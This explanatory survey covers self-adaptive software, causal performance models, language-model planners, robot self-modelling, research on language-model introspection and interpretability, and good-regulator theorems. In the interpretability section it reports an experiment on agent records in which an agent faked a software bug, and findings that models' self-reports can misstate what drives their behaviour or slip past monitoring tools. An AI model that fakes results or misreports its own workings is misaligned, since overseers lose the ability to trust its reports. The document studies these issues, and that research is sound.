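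Once the site was running, FUSION changed it only when it missed one of its eight goals. FUSION then chose the best combination of the features that affected that goal, which were 5 to 8 of the 78 in the experiments. It compared each prediction with the measured result and refitted the formulas whenever the average error over the last ten observations exceeded 5%.

In one test, Esfahani and colleagues made a database index fail, so the site had to search a whole table to find an entry. FUSION's predictions of response time were wrong by 54% on average over the first ten observations. It then relearned the formula, and the error fell below 5%. A queueing model, which calculates delays from a description of the software, was wrong by an average of 80%, because its description still included a working index. Both had been about equally accurate in normal traffic. When the researchers flooded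 the site with random requests, FUSION kept relearning the formula but never got its error down to 5%, because there was no stable pattern to learn.

Immediately after each disruption, FUSION had to act on outdated formulas. Esfahani and colleagues checked one feature's effect on two measures and found that the formulas still predicted the direction of the effect correctly, even where they got its size wrong. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that hand-written signs, which record only whether a feature raises or lowers a measure, may stay correct longer than precise numbers when conditions change. All these tests used simulated traffic. FUSION could not invent features, so it could fix a problem only if the engineers had provided a feature that would help.

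### Misleading logs

A system that learns from its own records has another difficulty, which is that it usually had a reason for each change it made. Suppose that the reminder service has a new patient, whose good and bad weeks depend on an illness. The service turns repetition on mostly when things are going badly. After 100 weeks, its log shows these percentages of doses taken:

| | Repetition off | Repetition on |
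|---|---|---|
| Good weeks | 80% (40 weeks) | 85% (10 weeks) |
| Bad weeks | 40% (10 weeks) | 50% (40 weeks) |
| All weeks | 72% | 57% |

Repetition helps in both kinds of week, by 5 points in good weeks and 10 in bad ones. But the overall averages make it look harmful:

- off: (40 × 80 + 10 × 40) / 50 = 72
- on: (10 × 85 + 40 × 50) / 50 = 57

A service that compared only these averages would switch repetition off, because it appears to lose 15 doses per 100. The kind of week is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the structure in use and the result. If the service tossed a coin each week to decide whether to use repetition, about half the weeks in each group would be good ones. The expected averages would be (85 + 50) / 2 = 67.5% with repetition and (80 + 40) / 2 = 60% without, so repetition's true average effect is a gain of 7.5 percentage points.

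In the notation of causal inference, 57% is the average *given* that repetition is on, and 67.5% is the average under *do*(repetition on), an *intervention* that sets repetition regardless of the kind of week. A system deciding whether to change itself needs the second average.

Adaptation loops tend to produce confounded logs because they change the structure when something goes wrong. But unlike most observers, they can record exactly what triggered each change. If the service always logs the reading that its rule used, and nothing else influenced the switch, it can remove the bias by comparing weeks with the same reading. For each reading, it still needs some weeks with repetition and some without. If the rule turned repetition on in every bad week, the log would contain no bad weeks without repetition to compare.

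### Causal performance models

*Unicorn* (Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in measurements of computer hardware. In its example, a system seemed to do more work per second when it had more cache misses. A cache miss should slow the system down, because the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. But the system had automatically changed its cache policy during the measurements, and under each policy, more misses went with less work per second.

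Their method, Unicorn, tries to avoid such errors by learning a graph with arrows that run from causes to effects. The graph contains the system's options, its results (such as speed and energy use) and the events in between, such as cache misses. Engineers can rule out impossible arrows, for example from a result back to an option. Unicorn then works as follows:

1. A person poses a question, such as which options caused a slowdown.
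2. Unicorn measures a first batch of structures and uses statistical tests to find which variables are directly related and, where possible, which way the arrows run. If a direction is still unclear and there is no sign of a simple hidden common cause, it picks the direction that needs less random noise to explain the data.
3. It estimates the effect of each option and chooses the next structure to measure, mostly by changing options with large effects.
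4. It updates the graph with the new measurement and repeats the process until it runs out of budget or keeps choosing the same structure.
5. It answers the question from the graph, or reports that the question has no answer without further data or assumptions.

Iqbal and colleagues tested their method, Unicorn, on a real complaint. A developer moved a program that recognises scenes in video to a more powerful circuit board, and the program slowed from 17 frames a second to 4. After two days of discussion, forum users traced the problem to five wrong settings and suggested a fix that raised the speed to 23 frames a second. Unicorn identified the same five settings in 22 minutes and reached 28. Two older automated methods each took four hours, reached 24 and 21, and also changed several unrelated options.

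Unicorn attributed the largest effect to a compiler setting, which affected speed by changing how often the processor switched between tasks. This comes close to the most demanding grade of knowledge, at least for function, because it identifies both the part responsible and how it acted. But the explanation depends on the graph being correct. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that a graph learned from limited data may differ from the real one, and the rule about random noise in the second step can choose the wrong direction.

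The other expected advantage is that causal effects should carry over to new hardware or a new workload better than correlations do. A correlation may depend on conditions peculiar to one machine, such as its rule for changing cache policy. Iqbal and colleagues compared a causal model with an ordinary regression model on a video-analysis system with 53 options, running on two different boards. They ranked each model's terms by strength on each board. The correlation between the two boards' rankings was only 0.07 for the regression model and 0.49 for the causal model. The causal model's prediction error also changed little between boards. However, the 0.49 has a reported *p*-value of 0.76, which means that chance alone could easily produce a figure that high. The ranking comparison is therefore weak evidence that causal models transfer better, although the argument for expecting it is sound.

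Researchers are still developing causal methods of this kind. *PromiseTune* (2025) uses causal analysis to tune software settings. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026) treats processor evaluation as a confounding problem, and reports that existing approaches, including randomised trials and a standard benchmark suite, were either inefficient or unreliable in controlled experiments. Randomisation removes the bias in the reminder service's log, but randomised trials can still be inefficient.

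### Language models as planners

A language model may need fewer trials because it already has general information about servers and software from its training. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey, presents the direct use of language models for planning as a new approach to self-adaptation.

Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *POLARIS*, and tested it on SWIM, a simulated web application. POLARIS could change the number of servers, up to three, and the share of pages that included optional content. One language model, the "reasoner", read the measurements, looked up similar past episodes and used a statistical model to predict the effect of a change before proposing it. A simple checker rejected proposals that broke fixed limits, and a hand-written rule took over when responses became too slow.

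A second language model, the "meta-learner", periodically reviewed the record and rewrote the reasoner's instructions and thresholds. For instance, if the record showed that emergencies tend to follow when the servers reach 80% of capacity, the meta-learner could lower the danger threshold in the instructions from 90% to 80%, so that the reasoner adds a server earlier. An engineer can read what the system has learned about its own structure, because it is written as a line of text in the instructions.

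| System managing SWIM | Total utility | Late responses | Optional content shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 5,445 | 6.2% | 95% |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 5,294 | 6.0% | 94% |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash, no meta-learner | 3,904 | 18.2% | 89% |
| CobRA, a method from control theory | 5,378 | 3.3% | 89% |

POLARIS beat CobRA by about 1% with GPT-5 but scored lower than CobRA with Gemini Flash. Pandey and colleagues took CobRA's figures from an earlier study rather than rerunning CobRA. With GPT-5, POLARIS showed more optional content than CobRA but had nearly twice the share of late responses. Whether visitors would prefer that depends on how much they value the optional content, and the utility formula fixed that value in advance.

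Part of the meta-learner's 1,390-point contribution may have come from better use of the tools, and only part from better information about servers. In another version, the reasoner received the past episodes and predictions automatically instead of having to request them. Removing the meta-learner from that version lowered the score by only 426 points.

In a second test, POLARIS chose among image-recognition models that differed in speed and accuracy. Its median response took 0.096 seconds, compared with 0.132 seconds for an existing method, and it switched models 112 times, compared with 865. But its average recognition confidence was lower, at 0.688 compared with 0.729. These results show a trade-off, although Pandey and colleagues describe POLARIS as consistently better than the alternatives.

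Language models can also produce plans that fail. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) has a language model write controllers that a system can reuse in different environments. Before each run, a separate program uses a mathematical model of the current environment to calculate whether the controller is likely enough to meet the requirements. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model rather than the reliability of the language model.

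### Robots that learn their own bodies

Software usually has a correct list of its own parts, but a damaged robot may not, and has to work out its structure from how it moves. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that did this. It had information about what its parts were, but not about how they fitted together.

The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then generated several candidate self-models, each a simulated body that roughly reproduced the readings, and searched for the movement on which these candidates disagreed most. If one simulated body would tip left and another right, making the movement would count against at least one of them. The robot made that movement next and repeated the cycle. After 16 movements, it used the best self-model to work out a way of walking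 in simulation, then used that way of walking on the real body.

The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot's readings no longer matched its predictions, so it revised its self-models and found a different way to walk. A revised self-model could predict the effects of movements the damaged robot had never made, so the robot did not need a plan written in advance for this damage.

Its way of choosing tests also suits systems that can run only a few trials, because a test for which the candidate models predict different results is likely to rule some of them out. By contrast, Kim and Park's robot explored at random, and Unicorn favours options that seem to have large effects, even if those effects are already fairly clear. The reminder service could also choose trials for which its models predict different results, although the most informative trial might be bad for the patient.

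Later robots learn from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022), Chen, Kwiatkowski, Vondrick and Lipson trained a neural network on views of a robot arm from five cameras. Given the arm's joint angles, the network predicts which points in space the arm will occupy, so the robot can plan movements around obstacles. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2025) describes robots that learn a self-model from short videos of their own movements and use it to detect and recover from damage.

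### The quantity to predict

In each of these cases, a person chose the quantity that the system learned to predict or improve. Kim and Park state that developers have to work out the reward by hand from the system's goals. A user of Unicorn has to pose the question. POLARIS has instructions to keep response times under a second, show as much optional content as possible and use few servers. The four-legged robot learned the shape of its own body, but the researchers decided it should walk forward.

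FUSION came closest to measuring something about customers. One of its eight goals was "quote quality", which the site scored by what the customer did after seeing the prices: 0 for leaving, 1 for booking and 2 for paying. This is a reasonable proxy, but a poor fare also scores 2 if the customer pays for it because the flight leaves tomorrow.

FUSION compares its predicted score with the measured one, which can reveal that an index has failed or that a feature has stopped helping. But if customers kept paying while becoming less satisfied, the predictions would stay accurate and nothing would prompt FUSION to relearn. Better trials, causal graphs and self-models don't solve this problem, because they improve the prediction of a quantity without testing whether it is the right one to predict.

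Some researchers want systems to revise their goals as well. *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Dusparic and Cardozo, 2021) describes what this would require. A system would have to recognise that it can't reach a goal, judge whether partly reaching it is better than failing, find a suitable substitute and learn to achieve that. The work is a position paper without experiments, and it treats most of these steps as open problems. It suggests that a system could start by offering a person substitute goals and a list of the states it can reach. To choose a suitable substitute by itself, the system would need information about the purpose of the original goal. A formula that predicts response time, for example, doesn't include the reasons people wanted pages to load quickly.

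## How much do language models know about their own workings?

FUSION could learn which features slowed down its travel site because engineers had listed all 78 of them. A language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, has no such list. Its structure is mostly billions of learned weights, and nothing records what each one does. It also does not receive its weights as input when it answers a question, whereas a program that rewrites its own code can read that code.

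Language models can talk fluently about themselves, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because their training texts include people's descriptions of their own minds. Training can also teach a model true statements about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so. Experimenters therefore look for facts about a model that it could not have learned from text.

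A model could have three kinds of self-knowledge. Suppose a language model wrote the messages for the medicine-reminder service:

- Knowledge of its *dispositions* would let it report that it tends to write long messages.
- Knowledge of its *current state* would let it report that it is treating this patient as hard of hearing.
- Knowledge of *causes* would let it identify the weights that make its messages long.

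Only knowledge of causes includes how a model's structure produces its function. A model could correctly report its dispositions and current state without any information about which of its parts produce them.

### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers then gave it the list in a separate run and compared its actual answer with the prediction. The model had to make its predictions without first writing out any reasoning.

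When first asked about their own behaviour, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task that the training had left out.

A model might achieve this just by learning patterns from the examples. If so, another model should learn them equally well from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o to predict Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and the reverse:

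| Model whose answers they tested | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage held in both directions, so it did not come from one model being generally better. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on systems that change themselves. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but none of the new examples involved self-prediction. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly kept up with the change in its weights.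 A stored table of past results, like the one Kim and Park's battle robot used, would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally compute "Fuji" and then output "u". If this is right, the model predicts its behaviour by running the same computation that produces it, without needing a description of that computation. This would explain why the models failed on longer answers, such as predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. The models also didn't always predict their own behaviour better than other models could. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's doubts or hints, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

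*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for the advantage. Two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, and these differences alone could make one a poor predictor of the other. Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would suggest. This weakens the case for calling the ability introspection. It matters less to someone who only wants correct predictions, since predictions that rely on similarity can still be accurate.

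*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It introduces tests meant to separate self-modelling from guesses that an outsider could make. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (the rules they use to choose what to do) and acquire it without special training. But a model's performance did not readily carry over from one task to another.

### Describing learned tendencies

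A model that correctly predicts single answers might still be unable to describe the tendency behind them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked them to describe it. Lindsey summarises one case, in which a model that had learned to make risky choices was asked about its predisposition when choosing between lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* mentions another, in which a model trained to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure.

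An outsider who read the training examples could reach the same conclusion, so the description might summarize the examples rather than the resulting model. This is less likely in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who left the model's weights unchanged and trained it to take risks only through a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. The model could still describe the tendency, which Lindsey takes as a sign that at least part of the description comes from inside the model.

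Plunkett and colleagues made the facts harder to guess by fine-tuning GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated importance weights. A model might learn, for instance, to count the price of a flat three times as heavily as its size. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from what people usually want.

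*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits this experiment with strong controls, but notes that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them. The difference would matter in a self-adapting system, because a stored description could become outdated when the system changes. An importance weight here is part of the model's decision rule, so reporting it correctly does not identify any of the billions of network weights that implement the rule.

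### Detecting an implanted concept

While a language model reads and writes, its weights produce *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the activations change with every word and make up the model's current state. To check a model's report about its activations, a researcher needs to know what they represent. Lindsey therefore inserted a known concept into them.

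Lindsey gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the request "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words, and recorded its activations. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern representing each word. Lindsey then told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, added one of these patterns to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, Claude had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because Claude could otherwise have started talking about bread, for example, and inferred the injection from its own words.

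Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injected patterns produced no extra yeses to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model more likely to say yes. But when Lindsey asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

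Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in models with publicly available weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that these models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant its later training had produced, so this ability seems to depend largely on that training and less on the initial training on text.

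Singh and colleagues doubt that such detection shows a model monitoring its own state. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

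A general alarm of this kind could still be useful in an adaptation loop. But an alarm that responds the same way to a strange prompt and to altered activations doesn't show whether the environment or the system itself has changed, and the system would need that information to repair itself.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had calculated from its activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well, so the model may not have used any information about its own state. When the labels were unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

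Introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense requires more than privileged access to information. Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations, including its judgement that a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare introspection to what a *reflective* computer program does. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A fixed rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large might often be right, but it would contain no such description. They conclude that these experiments don't establish introspection in language models, without concluding that the models lack it.

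### Information that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the model for the information that its reports draw on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a model's activations make it ready to say, even if it never says them. The lens starts from a simple question: if a researcher slightly changed the activations at one layer, how would that change the activations at the final layer, where the model chooses its words? The average answer is a table of numbers, or matrix:

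*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) denotes the activations at layer *l* and position *t* in the text, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 sample texts separates what an activation generally makes the model ready to say from its effect in one particular sentence. Multiplying the model's current activations by *J*(*l*), then applying the model's usual final step for choosing words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

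For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time. The lens had therefore found information that the model was using.

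Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens picks out the *J-space*. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and to name it. When they swapped in the J-space part of a different concept, that concept moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder at the same strength. So a model's reports about what it has in mind seem to draw on a small part of its activity.

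The rest of that activity can control behaviour without affecting what the model reports. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right place, which requires some count of characters, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Changing those numbers changed its answer to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines.

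In these altered runs, Claude's answers were misleading about what was guiding its writing. They depended on its internal state, but on a different part from the one that controlled the behaviour.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although outsiders have begun to check it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains comments that Anthropic invited from several experts. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The findings also do not settle the dispute about introspection. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the J-space holds representations of the model's own states or just information that is easier to put into words.

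### Tracing behaviour to its causes

Language models do worst at explaining how they produced an answer. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work from the same group at Anthropic, which found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A model can give a plausible account without any information about its own method, because schoolbooks explain how people add.

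Lindsey's study includes another example of a made-up explanation. Lindsey forced Claude to respond with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that response, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for having thought of it. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence that it has some access to them.

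None of these experiments shows a model identifying which of its own parts caused a behaviour. Outside tools can do some of this. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work inside, have several, which Gurnee and colleagues compare:

| Tool | What it supplies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a test for one concept chosen by the researcher | can find information that the model holds but does not use |
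| Sparse dictionary learning | a breakdown of activations into many separate features | is expensive, and someone must interpret each feature |
| Attribution graph | the features that led to a particular output | does not show what the model is generally ready to say |
| Jacobian lens | a ranked list of words for any set of activations | covers only concepts with a single-word name |
| Free-text description | a description of several concepts and how they relate | is expensive, and the description may be made up |

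Researchers can also learn what a representation does by removing it and measuring what the model can no longer do, and self-reports can't replace this test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position across a wide band of layers, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. It could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The four-legged robot learned about its body in a similar way, by moving it.

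The same method can explain why a change to a model worked. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then gave it 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and asked it to summarise the agent's progress, without asking for any reflection. On a scale from 0 (admits the fake) to 1 (presents it as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 before fine-tuning to 0.07 after.

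The lens showed that, after the training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the model before it wrote its summary. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same suppression left the original model at 0.25. They therefore traced most of the improvement to representations that the training had strengthened. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, suppressing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement, so some of it must have come from elsewhere in the model.

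A self-adapting system could in principle apply such tools to itself, since reading the lens takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. In this experiment, however, people chose honesty as the behaviour to explain, scored it with a separate language model, and listed the words to suppress. Gurnee and colleagues also warn against relying on the lens alone to detect harmful behaviour, because a sufficiently practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did. Asking the model might not reveal such a behaviour either, because its reports draw mainly on the J-space, which is a small part of its activity.

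## Does reliable performance show that a system has learned cause and effect?

A language model's description of itself can be wrong about what controls its behaviour, and tools for inspecting its internals reveal only part of its activity, so performance may be better evidence of what a system has learned. If a system keeps serving people well as conditions change, luck is a poor explanation, so perhaps the system must contain a model of what makes the service good. An engineer who accepted this argument could infer that a system has such a model from its performance record alone.

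Whether a system's success shows that it has a model of the world is open to dispute. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting needs no internal description of it. Several theorems bear on this dispute, but their definitions of "success" and "model" differ.

### The good regulator theorem

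*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) sets out to prove that anyone who controls a complex system has to build a model of it. In the theorem, the controlled system produces an event *S* and a regulator produces a response *R*, which together determine an outcome *Z*. For the reminder service, *S* might be whether the patient has forgotten a dose, *R* the message and *Z* what happens to the pill.

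The regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcomes constant. Conant and Ashby measure this by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more evenly spread:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

An optimal regulator makes *H*(*Z*) as small as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each of the system's events, given by a mapping *h*: *S* → *R*.

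To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then use the response with the rarer outcome a little less and the other a little more. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy. (With two outcomes, for example, going from a 60/40 split to 70/30 lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.) But an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible, so all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a mapping from events to responses.

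Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator could satisfy the theorem just by copying its input. A regulator that responded to every event in the same way could also satisfy it, so a service that always repeated its message might count as a model of the patient. According to a reader's review of Wentworth's post, the mathematician John Baez also doubts that the 1970 paper proves what it set out to prove.

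The definition of success is also a problem for anyone interested in value, because it counts a constant outcome as a success even if the outcome is bad. If no patient ever took a pill, the outcome would be constant and its entropy would be zero. Conant and Ashby describe another definition, in which a regulator succeeds by keeping outcomes within a set of good ones, but they don't use it in the proof.

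Conant and Ashby also make a point that is more useful for self-adapting systems. They argue that a regulator that waits for errors can never be perfect. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body produce more heat, but by then the error has already happened. Nerves in the skin can detect cold air and start the response before the blood cools. The reminder service waits for errors, because it turns on repetition only after acknowledgements have fallen short. To act sooner, it would need information about what causes the shortfall.

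### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth also objects that the 1970 proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, while a real regulator has only partial readings. In his own theorem, the regulator first receives some readings and stores a summary of them. Later it receives information about which decision it has to make, and it must choose well using only that information and the summary. To save storage, the summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

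Suppose one morning's readings imply a 30% chance that the patient will be ill by evening, and another morning's imply 40%. If the service only ever has to decide whether to call a nurse, and a call is worthwhile above 50%, it can store the same summary on both mornings. But if it might also have to decide whether to speak the message, and speaking is worthwhile above 35%, it has to store different summaries. With a wide enough range of possible decisions, every difference in probability matters to at least one of them. The smallest adequate summary is then equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the readings.

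This is a much better reason to expect an internal model, and it applies most naturally to systems whose goals may change. But the theorem requires optimal decisions and a summary with no wasted space, and few real systems meet either condition. The model also describes the state of the world rather than the effects of changing it. A service could store the exact probability that a patient is ill without storing anything about what causes the illness.

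Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend the original idea in a different way. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, but show that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having one. In this version the model is part of the observer's interpretation, so it isn't evidence that the system has learned anything.

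### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result about cause and effect. Their measure of success is *regret*, the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best possible policy, or rule for making decisions. If π is the agent's policy and π* the best one, then:

regret = 𝔼[*U* under π*] − 𝔼[*U* under π]

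A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it must act. Richens and Everitt study shifts caused by interventions on the environment. A *local* intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing it at a value. The agent must also handle mixtures of interventions, in which each happens with a set probability.

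Their theorem says that if an agent has the best policy for every such mixture, its policies determine the causal graph of the environment and the probabilities that go with it. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The decision affects utility directly, without first changing anything else in the environment that affects utility.
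- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The utility function is already known.
- The agent has information about which shift has occurred, and responds without further training.

Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge their risks at once, without testing random decisions first, and so needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

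An invented example shows how an observer could recover a causal link from a system's choices alone. The observer wants to find out whether a painkiller causes drowsiness. The reminder service can send a loud message, which scores 1 if the patient is drowsy when the dose is due and 0 otherwise, or a quiet message, which scores the reverse.

1. The observer specifies that the patient has been given the painkiller. The service chooses the loud message, which shows only that drowsiness is more likely than not.
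2. The observer now specifies a mixture. With probability *q* the patient gets the painkiller, and otherwise something keeps the patient awake. The service chooses the quiet message when *q* is small and the loud one when *q* is near 1.
3. By trying different values, the observer finds that the choice switches at *q* = 0.625, where both messages must have the same expected score. If *p* is the chance of drowsiness on the painkiller, the loud message scores *pq* and the quiet one 1 − *pq*. These are equal when *pq* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.8.
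4. A similar test without the painkiller gives a chance of 0.3. The two figures come from interventions and they differ, so the painkiller causes drowsiness.

A log in which patients on painkillers were often drowsy could not establish that painkillers cause drowsiness, because illness might cause both the drowsiness and the painkiller use. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how regret affected the accuracy of the recovered model.

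The theorem recovers only variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. A system that is robust at raising a proxy must therefore have a causal model of what raises that proxy. If the service's utility is the number of acknowledgements, the variables might include the patient's hearing, drowsiness and distance from the device. Any benefit from the pill comes after the button press, so the service could meet every condition of the theorem without any information about that benefit.

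Such a model can still be useful for other purposes. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the variables the model covers. If somebody replaced acknowledgements with a better measure, the service could keep its model of hearing and drowsiness but would have to learn about anything else the new measure depended on.

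The theorem also requires more robustness than a performance record can show. A local intervention can leave a yes/no variable alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no, or flip it. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, not counting mixtures. A system that has coped with the few dozen changes it has met might fail on the next. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal a causal model, but a less complete one.

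A system can also perform well over the long run by relearning. FUSION, for example, coped with its failed database index only by fitting new formulas to new data, so the theorem does not imply that it had a causal model before the failure.

### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The decisions in its theorem are actions that change the environment, so the theorem comes closer to the case of a system that changes itself. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, also uses it for learned simulators and video generators.

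A goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for instance, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer could then recover a world model from the agent's policy, with an error of at most:

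|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

| Subgoals, *n* | Failure rate, δ | True probability, *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 201 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |

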